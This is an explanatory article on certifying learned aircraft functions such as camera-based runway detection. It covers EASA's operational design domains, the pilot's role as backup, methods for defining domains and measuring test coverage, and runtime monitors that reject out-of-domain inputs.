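# Operational design domain monitoring and the pilot as backup for automated aircraft functions

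## Automated aircraft functions and the pilot behind them

An automated aircraft function performs one of the tasks of flying without continuous input from a pilot. The oldest is the autopilot, which the American inventor Lawrence Sperry demonstrated near Paris in 1914; a modern airliner has many more. Each works only in some conditions. An automatic landing system, for example, has a wind limit, above which the crew lands by hand. Most functions in service likewise rely on a pilot to take over the task. Engineers now want to add functions that learn from data, such as one that finds a runway in a camera image, and many of their designs also keep the pilot as backup.

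### From autopilot to runway detection

A basic autopilot is a feedback loop. To hold altitude, it compares the measured altitude with the one the pilot selected, moves the elevator based on how large the difference is and how fast it is changing, and repeats this many times a second. On top of this, a flight management computer supplies the loop with targets from a stored route, and an autothrottle adjusts thrust to hold speed.

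Automatic landing extends the control loop to the ground. Antennas beside the runway transmit the two radio beams of the instrument landing system, and a receiver on board measures how far the aircraft is to the left or right of one and above or below the other. The autopilot steers to bring both deviations to zero. In roughly the last fifty feet, it uses a radio altimeter to measure height and raises the nose to soften the touchdown, a manoeuvre pilots call the flare.

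Automatic landing systems differ in how they respond to a fault. A fail-passive system disconnects and leaves the aircraft in trim, so the pilot can land or climb away. A fail-operational system has enough redundant channels to complete the landing itself after a failure. Airlines need fail-operational systems for the thickest fog, where a pilot who took over at the last moment would see too little to land.

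Camera-based runway detection would let aircraft land automatically without radio beams, which many airports lack. A neural network marks the edges or corners of the runway in the image from a forward-facing camera. Because the runway's dimensions are known, the system can then calculate the aircraft's position relative to it, and the rest of the guidance can work much as before. The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, includes a worked example of a visual landing guidance system, produced with the company Daedalean, and another, produced with Boeing, of a system that taxis the aircraft.

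### What changes when a function learns from data

The flare in a conventional automatic landing follows a formula that an engineer wrote to satisfy a requirement. Other engineers can trace the code back to that requirement, and testers can probe it at the heights and descent rates where its behaviour changes. Developers build a runway detector by training a neural network instead of writing a formula. They collect thousands of images in which people have marked the runway, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs lie close to the marks. The weights determine how the network will respond to a kind of image missing from the training set, such as a snow-covered runway under a low sun, but nobody can predict that response by inspecting them.

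EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, similarly says that developers may be unable to specify the behaviour of such systems fully through requirements, and that a change in operating context or data quality can disrupt them. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, goes further and calls the requirement-driven certification framework unsuitable for them. EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which moves much of the burden of proof from the code to the data and the training process.

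As part of that proof, the developer declares the conditions in which the learned component is designed to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of EASA's newest draft, EASA treats the declared domain as a proxy for the missing trace from requirement to behaviour. The developer cannot show which rule produced an output, but can show that the output arose in conditions the evidence covers. Outside the domain, the function may still be correct, but there is no evidence that it is, so something else has to be ready to do the task.

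Learned functions can also fail with less warning. When a radio beam drops out, the receiver raises a flag, and when one of two computers breaks, their outputs differ. A learned runway detector can report the wrong position while all its hardware is working. A second copy of the same network will report the same wrong position from the same image, so the usual remedy of duplicating the equipment does not expose the error.

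### Why the pilot's response counts in certification

Certification rules for large aeroplanes require more severe failures to be rarer. Under paragraph 25.1309 of both the European and the American certification codes, a catastrophic failure, which normally means the loss of the aircraft with many deaths, must be "extremely improbable". In the guidance, this means no more than about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. The limit is one in ten million for a hazardous failure and one in a hundred thousand for a major one, which cuts safety margins or adds noticeably to the crew's workload. Software does not wear out and has no comparable failure rate, so severity instead determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop it, from level A for catastrophic effects down to level E for none.

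A failure's severity depends on what happens afterwards, including how the pilot responds. If an autopilot wrongly pushes the nose down and nobody reacts, the result is catastrophic. If the pilot notices, disconnects it and recovers with a modest loss of height, the assessor may class the same fault as major. The permitted failure rate then rises ten-thousandfold, and the required development level may drop from A to C. The guidance allows this credit where the crew would get a clear indication and the response would need no exceptional skill or strength. It also treats numerical estimates of crew error as unfeasible. In effect, an assessor either gives no credit for the pilot's response or analyses the failure as if that response always succeeded.

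A rough calculation shows how much rests on that. Let λ be the number of times per flight hour that a function gets into a situation which would destroy the aircraft unless a pilot took over, and let p be the probability that the takeover fails. Catastrophes then happen at the rate

λ × p.

If λ is one in a hundred thousand, p must be no more than one in ten thousand to stay within the limit of one in a billion, which is already demanding for a human being. λ may be higher for a function that leaves its domain whenever the light is wrong or the runway markings are unusual, because it then depends on weather and airports as well as on broken parts. At one dangerous departure per thousand hours, the pilot could fail only once in a million takeovers. Assessors do not do this calculation for pilots because they have no accepted value of p.

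### What makes a pilot a backup

A backup pilot does not perform the automated task but has to take it over when the function stops or fails. Several other roles look similar from outside the cockpit. The flying pilot controls the aircraft's path, by hand or by choosing the autopilot's targets. A monitoring pilot checks the instruments and the colleague's actions, and speaks up when something is wrong. A supervising pilot watches an automated function and overrides it on their own judgement. An approving pilot receives a proposal from the system, which waits for consent before acting.

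One way to tell these apart is by what happens if the pilot does nothing. A proposal that nobody approves lapses. If a supervising pilot looks away for a minute, the flight loses a layer of protection but continues normally as long as the function works. If the function has stopped and the backup pilot does nothing, nobody is doing the task.

One person often holds several roles at once. During an automatic landing, the captain supervises the system and is also its backup. Supervising helps with the second role, because a captain who has followed the approach already knows the aircraft's speed, height and configuration. As the function improves, the pilot has less to supervise. A pilot who has stopped watching, or whose duties no longer include watching, is only a backup and must begin each takeover by working out what is happening.

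EASA sorts AI-based systems by how much they leave to the human. The four levels in the table come from EASA's September 2026 paper, and the division of Level 3 into 3A and 3B comes from mefby's account of the draft.

| Level | What the system does | What remains for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to decisions | All decisions and actions |
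| 1: augmentation and assistance | Supports perception, analysis or the choice between options | The decision and the action |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Makes decisions or takes actions automatically | Oversight, with the power to override |
| 3: advanced automation | Performs operations with limited or no real-time human intervention | At 3A, stepping in after an alert; at 3B, no part in the operation |

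Most cockpit AI currently on show is low on this scale. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, from September 2026, describes a system by the firm Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information and compare options in emergencies and other decisions. The company stresses that the pilot decides, which would put the system at Level 1. The level depends more on how a system is used than on its technology. The same runway detector would be at Level 1 if it drew an outline on a display for a pilot flying by hand, and at Level 2 if it steered the autopilot while the pilot watched. At Level 3A it would land the aircraft while a human, perhaps on the ground, waited for an alert. Backup pilots also supervise at Level 2, while at Level 3A their role is closest to backup alone. The levels do not specify how long the human has to respond, which can differ by minutes between two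 systems at the same level.

### Where the rules stand

No aviation authority has yet finished a general set of rules for learned functions. EASA's public work is the furthest along. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates the second issue of the agency's concept paper to 6 March 2024 and the current phase of the programme, which includes rulemaking, to 2024–2027. The second issue covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, and in it EASA describes the objectives as usable but not yet definitive guidance. EASA reports that it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a single project when the existing code does not cover a novel feature.

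The first formal proposal, notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. An NPA is a draft rule that EASA puts out for comment. This one contains detailed specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and responds to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. EASA took comments until 10 March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that the agency had not yet responded to them.

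A second proposal is meant to adapt this general framework to the separate fields of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it would come in 2026, but on 10 September AVweb was still describing it as a future step. This proposal is probably the more important of the two for the backup pilot, because EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulations on air operations and on aircrew among those to be amended. Those regulations set Europe's rules for how crews operate and what training pilots must have. A manufacturer can therefore read a draft of what EASA will want to know about the neural network, but not yet how the agency would change the rules for the backup pilot.

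Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to operations where the human is remote or absent. According to mefby, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could also earn a one-level reduction in its required development rigour under the proposal, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Traditional certification gives no such credit for accidents avoided.

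The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap is a plan with guiding principles and imposes no requirements on applicants. One principle is to distinguish "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Learned AI is much easier to certify because the system that flies is the one the testers examined. Another principle is to avoid treating AI as a person, so the term "human-AI teaming", which EASA uses, fits the FAA's vocabulary less well.

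Both authorities rely on industry for the detailed engineering process. A joint group from the standards bodies SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE is writing it as ARP6983/ED-324. EASA described the standard as "under work" in March 2024. The agenda EASA (2025) issued for its AI conference in August 2025 lists talks by the joint group and the FAA. EASA's September 2026 overview of its AI work does not mention a finished standard, so its status is uncertain.

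### The safety argument in five premises

In that overview, EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Whether a backup pilot's role is realistic depends on five premises, which an imaginary case can illustrate. A camera-based function is steering an airliner as it descends through 300 feet towards a runway, and glare from a wet surface has begun to shift the detected runway to the left of the real one.

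1. **The safe conditions can be stated.** The developers must have known that glare of this kind causes errors and must have drawn the boundary of the domain accordingly. If they described the domain only by height, distance and time of day, the aircraft is still inside it on paper.

2. **Leaving them can be detected in time.** Something on board, or someone, has to notice that conditions have crossed the boundary. Height is easy to measure. Glare is harder, and the camera that it disturbs may be the only sensor that could reveal it.

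3. **The pilot is told and receives a controllable aircraft.** The system's side of the exchange is the handover, in which it gives up control. The warning has to make clear that the pilot must now fly, and the aircraft must not arrive banked, out of trim or too slow.

4. **The pilot has enough time.** At a typical approach speed an airliner at 300 feet is about 24 seconds from the ground. The time budget, which runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment at which a takeover can still succeed, is shorter than that, because climbing away also takes height. Detection uses up part of the budget before the pilot hears anything, and designers have to assume a reaction time for the rest.

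5. **The pilot is attentive and skilled enough.** Takeover is complete when the pilot has established control of the aircraft, and putting a hand on the controls is only its beginning. The pilot has to look up, see that the runway is not where the guidance places it, and then either correct by hand or abandon the landing, after what may have been months of approaches in which the function worked.

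The argument needs all five premises, and strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. Even an excellent pilot cannot respond to a warning that never comes. Improving one premise can also weaken another. A monitor set to warn at the slightest doubt gives the pilot more time but raises more false alarms, and pilots who have had many false alarms may respond more slowly to a real one. A function that almost never needs help gives the pilot little practice at taking over. If one takeover in ten thousand is allowed to fail, as in the milder of the two cases above, and the five premises contribute equally to the failures, each premise can fail only about once in fifty thousand takeovers.

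## How an operational design domain is defined

The first premise is that developers can state the conditions in which a learned function works. The other four premises depend on it, because a monitor can only check a flight against limits that developers have defined.

### Two domains and their neighbours

EASA asks for two descriptions of the operating conditions. The operational domain (OD) covers the whole AI-based system. It is the set of conditions in which the system should work as intended, in line with the concept of operations. That document describes who will use the system, for what purpose, and how. The ODD covers only the machine-learning component, which EASA calls the "AI/ML constituent". It lists the operating parameters, the range and distribution of each, and the dependencies between them, since the permitted range of one parameter may change with the value of another.

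EASA has both because aviation engineers' existing records of a new system's operating conditions are less formal than a learned component requires, and they lack the detail a developer needs to decide which training images to collect.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines an ODD for each model, a level below the component. A component consists of one or more models and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. This scheme feeds into the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard. A model's ODD is often smaller than the OD, but it can also be larger, because training on a wider range than the system will meet may make the model more robust.

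The term comes from road vehicles, where the standard SAE J3016 applies it to an entire driving system. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA adapted the definition but applies it at the component level, so a carmaker's ODD is closer to EASA's OD.

An ODD is easy to confuse with three other boundaries. The flight envelope is the set of altitudes and airspeeds at which the aircraft can safely fly. It concerns the airframe and engines, so an aircraft can be well within its envelope while low sun blinds the camera. The limitations in the flight manual, such as the maximum crosswind for an automatic landing, are instructions to the crew, so they have to use quantities that a crew can know. An ODD can include quantities that a pilot cannot check, such as image contrast. The training distribution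 is the spread of conditions in the data that the developers used. The ODD is a commitment about where the component will work, and a developer can declare one that the data only partly cover.

### How developers write a domain

EASA sets objectives for the two domains but does not prescribe how to define them. Werner and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), propose a five-step method: writing the concept of operations, defining the OD, breaking the system down into functions, defining an ODD for each learned component, and choosing the model's inputs and architecture. They tried it on PYCASX, an experimental collision-avoidance system whose neural networks compress a very large table of precomputed advice, such as when to climb or descend, to fit on aircraft computers.

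The developers first choose the parameters by going through the scenarios in the concept of operations, including some in which the system has left its intended conditions. They sort whatever matters under three headings: fixed scenery, the environment, and the aircraft that move through it. The ODD also has a fourth heading for effects that come from other parts of the system, such as errors in the GPS position. Leaving a parameter off the list amounts to claiming that it has no effect on the system, so somebody should check each omission.

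The OD of PYCASX covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and vertical speeds of up to 5,000 feet per minute, and it excludes adverse weather. The domain of the network that gives vertical advice omits absolute altitude, because the network uses only the height difference between the two aircraft. That difference can be up to 10,000 feet in either direction, which is the combined distance two aircraft would cover if each moved vertically toward the other at 5,000 feet per minute for 60 seconds, the longest warning time in the domain.

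The distribution of each parameter matters because a statistical estimate of how well a model will perform on new data holds only if the new data come from the same distribution as the old data. Werner and colleagues include a column for the distribution, but could fill it in only for parameters with a single constant value. The other entries can't be filled in until someone collects the data.

A table with one row per parameter cannot show how parameters depend on each other. For example, the flight rules in force may narrow the range of another parameter, but the table can list only the widest range that ever applies. The written domain then includes combinations that nobody meant to allow.

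Finally, the developers trace each ODD parameter back to the OD and record which sensor supplies it. Some parameters have no sensor. For example, the developers can note the weather in a camera image while collecting data, but in flight the weather appears only as a pattern in the image, so a monitor has no weather reading to check, even if the parameter is well defined.

Werner and colleagues include the pilot's reaction time in the finished ODD tables, because a network that allows for this delay has to give its advice earlier. Following previous research, they set the reaction time to zero seconds, which, taken literally, excludes every flight with a human pilot from the ODD.

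The choice of parameters also varies between teams, even for a function whose inputs are a handful of numbers. MLEAP, an EU-funded research project on approving machine learning, had specified a domain for horizontal collision avoidance with six parameters. Werner and colleagues list sixteen for the equivalent network. The shorter list omits the type of aircraft, so a dataset of helicopters would satisfy it. It also omits how fast the pilot's own aircraft can turn, which can change the best advice.

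### Two worked examples

An operational design domain is harder to define for functions that rely on a camera. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a DLR project on air taxis. Before landing, a learned detector searches images from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing pad, and the aircraft must abort the landing if it finds any. The team used a drone in place of the air taxi and published the operational design domains for both aircraft.

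| Parameter | OD (whole aircraft) | ODD (person detector) | Reason for the ODD range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | A person fills fewer pixels from higher up |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Speed blurs the image; first tests in this range gave clear ones |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° | Tilt changes how a person looks; this was the first estimate of the tilt in normal manoeuvres |
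| Area | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield, by phase of the mission | The background stays uniform |
| Light and weather | Daylight, good weather | No range; separate checks on image brightness, saturation, entropy and edges | Dark or badly blurred images can be filtered out |

A person covers about a sixth as many pixels from a height of 50 metres as from 20 metres, and a quarter as many from 100 metres as from 50. Torens and colleagues set the ranges from their available training data and engineering judgement, not by calculating when the detector fails, so the 50-metre limit marks the end of their evidence. The detector may still work at 60 metres or already be poor at 45.

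The table also leaves a gap in the last 20 metres of every landing, which lie inside the OD but outside the ODD. The system as a whole is still supposed to work there, so it needs another way to determine that the pad is clear, even if that is only the detector's last output from above 20 metres. Gaps like this are a normal result of having two domains. Responsibility for each one has to be assigned, and in many designs it goes to the pilot.

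The second example is runway detection. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses LARD, a dataset of runway images for landing approaches, with a cone-shaped domain. The cone extends from 3 nautical miles to 0.08 nautical miles (about 150 metres) before the runway, and fixed limits on the angles define its sides. On a standard three-degree approach, the aircraft descends through the cone from roughly 1,000 feet above the ground to well under 100 feet.

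A cone expresses the dependency between distance and sideways position. Its limits are angles, so the permitted sideways error in metres shrinks as the aircraft gets closer. One degree off the centreline is about 97 metres at the far end and less than 3 metres at the near end. Separate ranges for distance and sideways position would either forbid harmless errors far out or allow dangerous ones close in.

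Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 showed the runway from inside the cone, and more than a third showed it from outside. Dario and colleagues note that in theory neither the domain nor the training distribution has to contain the other, though they draw the training data inside the domain because authorities recommend collecting data to fit it. A developer who counted all 12,212 images as evidence for the domain would overstate the amount of evidence by more than half.

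The cone is also defined only by geometry. At 300 feet, the airliner in the earlier example would be about a nautical mile out and well inside the cone, despite the glare on the wet runway.

### What the data can look like

Kaakai and colleagues classify the data a component may receive by where they lie relative to the domain, and EASA uses nearly the same categories. The table illustrates the categories with invented cases for the person detector.

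| Category | Where the data lie | Case for the person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the domain | 35 m high at 5 m/s |
| Edge case | On the boundary, with one parameter at its limit | 50 m high at 5 m/s |
| Corner case | At a corner, with several parameters at their limits | 50 m high at 10 m/s |
| Outlier | Outside the range of at least one parameter | 60 m high |
| Inlier | Apparently inside, because of an error in handling the data | 40 feet (12 m), recorded as 40 m |
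| Novelty | Inside on every listed parameter, but outside if the list had been complete | 35 m high at 5 m/s, with long shadows that mislead the detector and that no parameter describes |

A data point's category depends on which domain it is compared with. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a component that works during take-off, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The component contains a model whose domain starts at zero feet, because too few take-offs from below sea level have been recorded to train it on. A take-off at Mach 0.4 from the lowest altitude is therefore a corner case for the component but an outlier for the model. The component has to handle it without the model, as the air taxi does in its last 20 metres.

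The speed limit in the same example is a mistake, because heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. The developers either meant to exclude these aircraft or missed a requirement, which they would discover when a cargo aircraft takes off. The error is fairly benign because speed is on the list, so a monitor would detect that it was too high.

Novelties are worse because the parameter that matters is one nobody listed. A monitor that checks height, speed and angle raises no alert, since all three are in range. EASA attributes novelties to insufficient characterisation of the ODD and lets developers extend the domain after analysing one. That is sensible, but somebody first has to recognise the novelty, possibly after it has caused an incident. The problem predates machine learning, as conventional airliners have met icing conditions outside their designers' assumptions.

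### Deriving the domain from recorded data

If experts forget parameters and cannot write down dependencies, an alternative is to define the domain from recorded operations. Werner and colleagues found EASA's text unclear on whether developers may do this or must derive the domain from requirements, and they chose the latter. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), also at DLR, proposed using recorded data in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, which first appeared in January.

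Their method treats each recorded condition as a point with one coordinate per parameter. Around each point xᵢ it places a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new condition x, these combine into a single score between 0 and 1:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

The score is close to 1 if x lies near even one recorded point, and close to 0 if x is far from all of them. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developers hold back some of the records and decide what share of genuine conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, for example 10%. If they also have records of conditions that must stay outside the domain, an algorithm narrows the nearby bells until the score at each of those points falls below a set cap.

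The resulting shape can bend and have holes, so it captures dependencies without anyone specifying them. Christensen and colleagues compared it with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points. They removed a region from a vertical collision-avoidance system's data and measured how much of that region each method wrongly admitted. The convex hull admitted 54.7% of the test points there. The new method admitted 4.2%, or 0.55% when it was also given the excluded points as constraints.

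They also tested the method against collision-avoidance domains that were already known, using 622,110 recorded points for vertical advice and 385,925 for horizontal. Over 99% of the conditions it accepted belonged to the known domain. At the 10% setting, however, it accepted only 59% of the test conditions inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either.

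For a safety function, it is better to exclude good conditions than to include dangerous ones. The more serious limit, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method finds where data are dense, not where operation is safe. It therefore includes a dangerous condition in the domain if that condition occurs often in the records. The method also cannot supply a missing parameter, since it uses only the coordinates that somebody chose to record. Christensen and colleagues present it as support for expert judgement, and it seems most useful as a cross-check to show where experts have declared a domain that no data support.

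### Why coverage is hard to prove

EASA also expects the test data to cover the whole domain and to be sufficiently complete and representative. A dataset is representative if its conditions occur about as often as they do in service, and complete if it includes data from every relevant part of the domain. These requirements conflict because a representative sample of ordinary approaches contains very few in a strong crosswind at dusk, while a dataset that covers every part of the domain equally doesn't reflect how often those conditions occur in ordinary flying.

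To check completeness, developers divide each parameter into intervals and examine every combination of intervals, called a cell. Ten parameters with ten intervals each already produce 10¹⁰ (ten billion) cells. A simulator that tested one cell every second would need more than 300 years to test them all.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to reduce the number of parameter combinations without discarding relevant ones. Developers first merge parameters that describe similar conditions. They then work out which parameters depend on each other and use those dependencies to remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot be dangerous. Finally, they divide what remains into cells and check that each contains at least one test. The output includes a list of the empty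 cells, which developers can turn into new test scenarios.

VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system used as a case study, has five variables: the height difference between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice to the pilot.

| Stage | Cells |
|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 |
| After fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice | 192,000 |
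| After removing encounters that the method treats as harmless | 76,416 |
| Cells with at least one of the 1.97 million recorded data points | 2,001 |

One group of harmless encounters follows from simple mechanics. The pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, about 53 feet per second, and a near-collision means passing within 100 feet. With τ seconds left, the other aircraft therefore matters only if the height difference is at most

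100 + 53.3 × τ feet.

At ten seconds, that distance is 633 feet, and anything further away cannot become a conflict within those ten seconds. At about 26 seconds or more, the formula covers the full 1,500 feet of the domain and removes no encounters. The second group is encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

The existing data covered 2.62% of the relevant cells. Stefani and colleagues expected a low figure, since nobody had designed those simulations for coverage. Before irrelevant cells were removed, the nearly two million data points had filled 6,455 cells, more than two-thirds of which were irrelevant under the method.

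There is some reason to doubt these reductions. By far the largest, from 55 million cells to 192,000, comes from holding two variables fixed, which is reasonable only if the intruder is in level flight and the previous advice does not affect whether the new advice is right. Removing encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart also looks harder to justify than the mechanical bound. These encounters are harmless as long as neither aircraft turns back, but a faulty network could advise a pilot to turn back. Stefani and colleagues describe the removal as conservative, but for these encounters, calling it conservative means assuming some of the correct network behaviour that the tests are meant to establish.

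A filled cell is also weak evidence, because a single data point fills it. Stefani and colleagues say this shows only that someone tested the region, and the network may have given the wrong answer there. They call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

All of this applies to five variables. The method does not yet handle categorical parameters with no natural order, and it has not yet been demonstrated on a large domain. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (August 2026) still finds no comprehensive process in the literature that meets EASA's two demands together.

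### Can the conditions be specified at all?

A more basic objection is that EASA asks engineers for a complete list of conditions, which they may be unable to provide. Dario and colleagues observe that developers mostly use machine learning because they cannot specify the domain well, and a model can learn from examples instead. If engineers could list everything that affects how a runway looks, they might be able to write rules for finding one and would not need a neural network.

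The best reply is that developers can specify the conditions for using the detector even if they can't specify the task it performs. They can write down the heights, distances, hours and weather in which an airline may switch it on, although nobody can write a rule that turns pixels into runway corners. Dario and colleagues accept that developers can specify conditions at this level. US rules already take this approach with pilots, requiring better visibility for landing when the captain is new to the aircraft type, although nobody can specify how a captain recognises a runway. On this view, the ODD has to define a region in which the developers have tested the network enough to trust it, but it need not describe everything that could confuse the network.

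The reply works well for collision avoidance, where the network's entire input is a few numbers with known ranges, but less well for cameras. An image contains millions of pixel values, and two images taken at the same height, distance and angle, with the same brightness, can still differ in ways that determine whether the detector is right. Testing inside the region helps only if the tests happen to include the relevant conditions missing from the domain's definition.

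Developers can shrink the domain to reduce the number of unexpected conditions within it. A detector restricted to dry runways around midday would encounter fewer of them, but it would also leave its domain far more often. Each time this happened during an approach, the pilot would have to take over, unless the aircraft could determine before the approach that conditions would be unsuitable.

The first premise therefore holds for quantities such as height, speed and position, but only partly for camera images. EASA's caution in its 2024 concept paper is consistent with this. Citing limited experience, EASA says it will at first accept only applications whose learned components do not need development level A or B, the two most rigorous. Credit for the pilot's response can lower a function from A to C, so the backup pilot may be both the reason a learned function qualifies for approval and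 the last protection against conditions missing from the domain.

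## Detecting in flight that a function has left its domain

The second premise is that someone or something on board detects in time that the aircraft has left the domain. The pilot could do this, but it adds to their workload, and no cockpit instrument displays the contrast of a camera image. Most designs therefore rely on a monitor, a program that runs alongside the learned function and rejects its output when a check fails.

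A monitor can err by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. A monitor that rejects everything catches every wrong answer, so the number of errors a monitor catches is of little use without the number of right answers it rejects.

### Three places to look

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they examine. An ODD monitor compares the measured conditions of the flight, such as height or bank angle, with the declared limits. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares the input, here the camera image, with the training images. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks the network's internal values or output for signs that the answer is wrong. The first two can run before the network, but the OMS monitor has to run after it. Dario and colleagues therefore connect the monitors in series and discard an image as soon as one monitor rejects it.

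In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks for checks that inputs lie within the specified range and distribution, and that outputs lie within set limits of performance and confidence. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that the guidance also calls for a check on what the network computes between input and output, and that this check has been missing.

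Researchers use the labels inconsistently. Many call a method OOD detection even when it reads the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues classify such methods as OMS monitors, because one can't tell from an alarm based on those values whether the image was unusual or the network misinterpreted an ordinary one.

### Checking the measured conditions

An ODD monitor is mostly a list of range rules. DLR writes its rules in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. An RTLola program declares which sensor values it reads and lists triggers, which are conditions that raise an alarm when they become true. Because the rules are explicit, engineers can verify them much as they verify conventional software.

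Torens, Gupta and colleagues generate the triggers automatically in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*. The developer enters the domain in a modelling tool, which exports each parameter and its limits to a text file. A second program turns every limit into a trigger. For the air-taxi person detector, the permitted height is 20 to 50 metres, and the developers added warning limits at 25 and 45 metres. A drone climbing at 2 metres per second would reach 50 metres two and a half seconds after passing the 45-metre warning limit.

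The generated triggers fire at 200 and 230 metres because the autopilot records height above sea level and the calculation puts the ground at 180 metres. The autopilot also logs height in millimetres, so somebody has to convert the units and match each name in the domain to a name in the log by hand. After a mistake here, the monitor still runs normally but checks the wrong number. For example, one of the project's two log files holds attitude setpoints, the angles the autopilot is aiming for, and in a gust the camera's actual tilt may differ from them.

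The team tested the generated monitors on logs from DLR's drone flights and from a simulated Boeing 737. In the simulator, a script changed the autopilot's targets to push the aircraft out of its domain. The monitors can report when an aircraft crosses its domain's limits, which confirms that the translation works but does not test whether those limits are correct.

DLR's drone also had monitors that checked its position against the four zones of its domain and a narrower tube around the planned route. A timer checked that the drone reached each waypoint soon enough. In one flight the drone stayed inside the tube for the whole mission but took too long to reach the fourth waypoint, which a check on position alone would have missed.

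Range rules can check a parameter that has no sensor only if developers can break it down into measurements. One proposed domain language, for example, defines light rain by the size of the drops and the rate at which they fall. Cloudiness and an urban setting are harder to measure. Torens and colleagues conclude that if a sensor is missing or has failed, the aircraft cannot establish whether it is inside the domain, so it cannot safely use the learned function.

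The runway detector's domain has four conditions: the runway has distinctive markings, the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, nothing hides the runway, and the weather is clear in daylight. The data attached to each image include the aircraft's position and attitude but not the weather, so the ODD monitor checks only the cone. The monitor also relies on an independent position source such as GPS, so a landing system meant to work when GPS fails would lose its ODD monitor when that happened.

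### Checking the image

An OOD monitor has to reduce an image of more than a million pixels to something it can compare with the training data. After interviewing experts on machine perception, Torens and colleagues chose four measures, each scaled between 0 and 1.

- Brightness is the average grey level of the image.
- Saturation is the average intensity of its colours, which haze reduces.
- Entropy stands in for contrast. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i, the entropy is H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), summed over the 256 levels and divided by its maximum of 8. A uniformly grey image scores 0.
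- Edges is the share of pixels at which a filter finds an abrupt change in brightness.

The developers calculate all four measures for every training image and fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, to each. They then cut off the tails, where they had few training images. In flight, the monitor calculates the same four measures and rejects the image if any of them falls in a tail.

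Four separate checks can miss an odd combination of ordinary values. The Mahalanobis distance deals with this by taking into account how the measures vary together:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here x holds the image's four measures, μ their averages over the training images, and S their covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of measures varies together. Suppose brightness and entropy have a correlation of 0.9 in training. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 1.5. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average on brightness and 1.5 below on entropy has a distance of about 6.7, although neither value is unusual alone.

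The developers still have to choose the distance at which to reject an image. A lower cutoff should limit the network to images it handles better, but it also leaves the aircraft without the network's output more often.

### Checking the network

Dario and colleagues use an OMS monitor called a box abstraction. They run the training images through the finished network and, for each runway it detects, record the numbers in the last layer before the output. They keep only the records from correct detections and sort these into groups. For each group, the monitor stores the smallest and largest value of every number. These ranges define a box with one dimension per number. The monitor rejects any new detection that lies outside every box. The check takes only a few comparisons per number, so it is fast enough for use in flight, and the network does not need retraining.

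The practice of leaving out incorrect detections comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. One of their image classifiers got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, and these few outliers stretched the boxes a long way. Removing them gave a small but consistent improvement across 54 tests, raising the average share of mistakes that a box monitor caught from 75% to 77% with almost no increase in false alarms.

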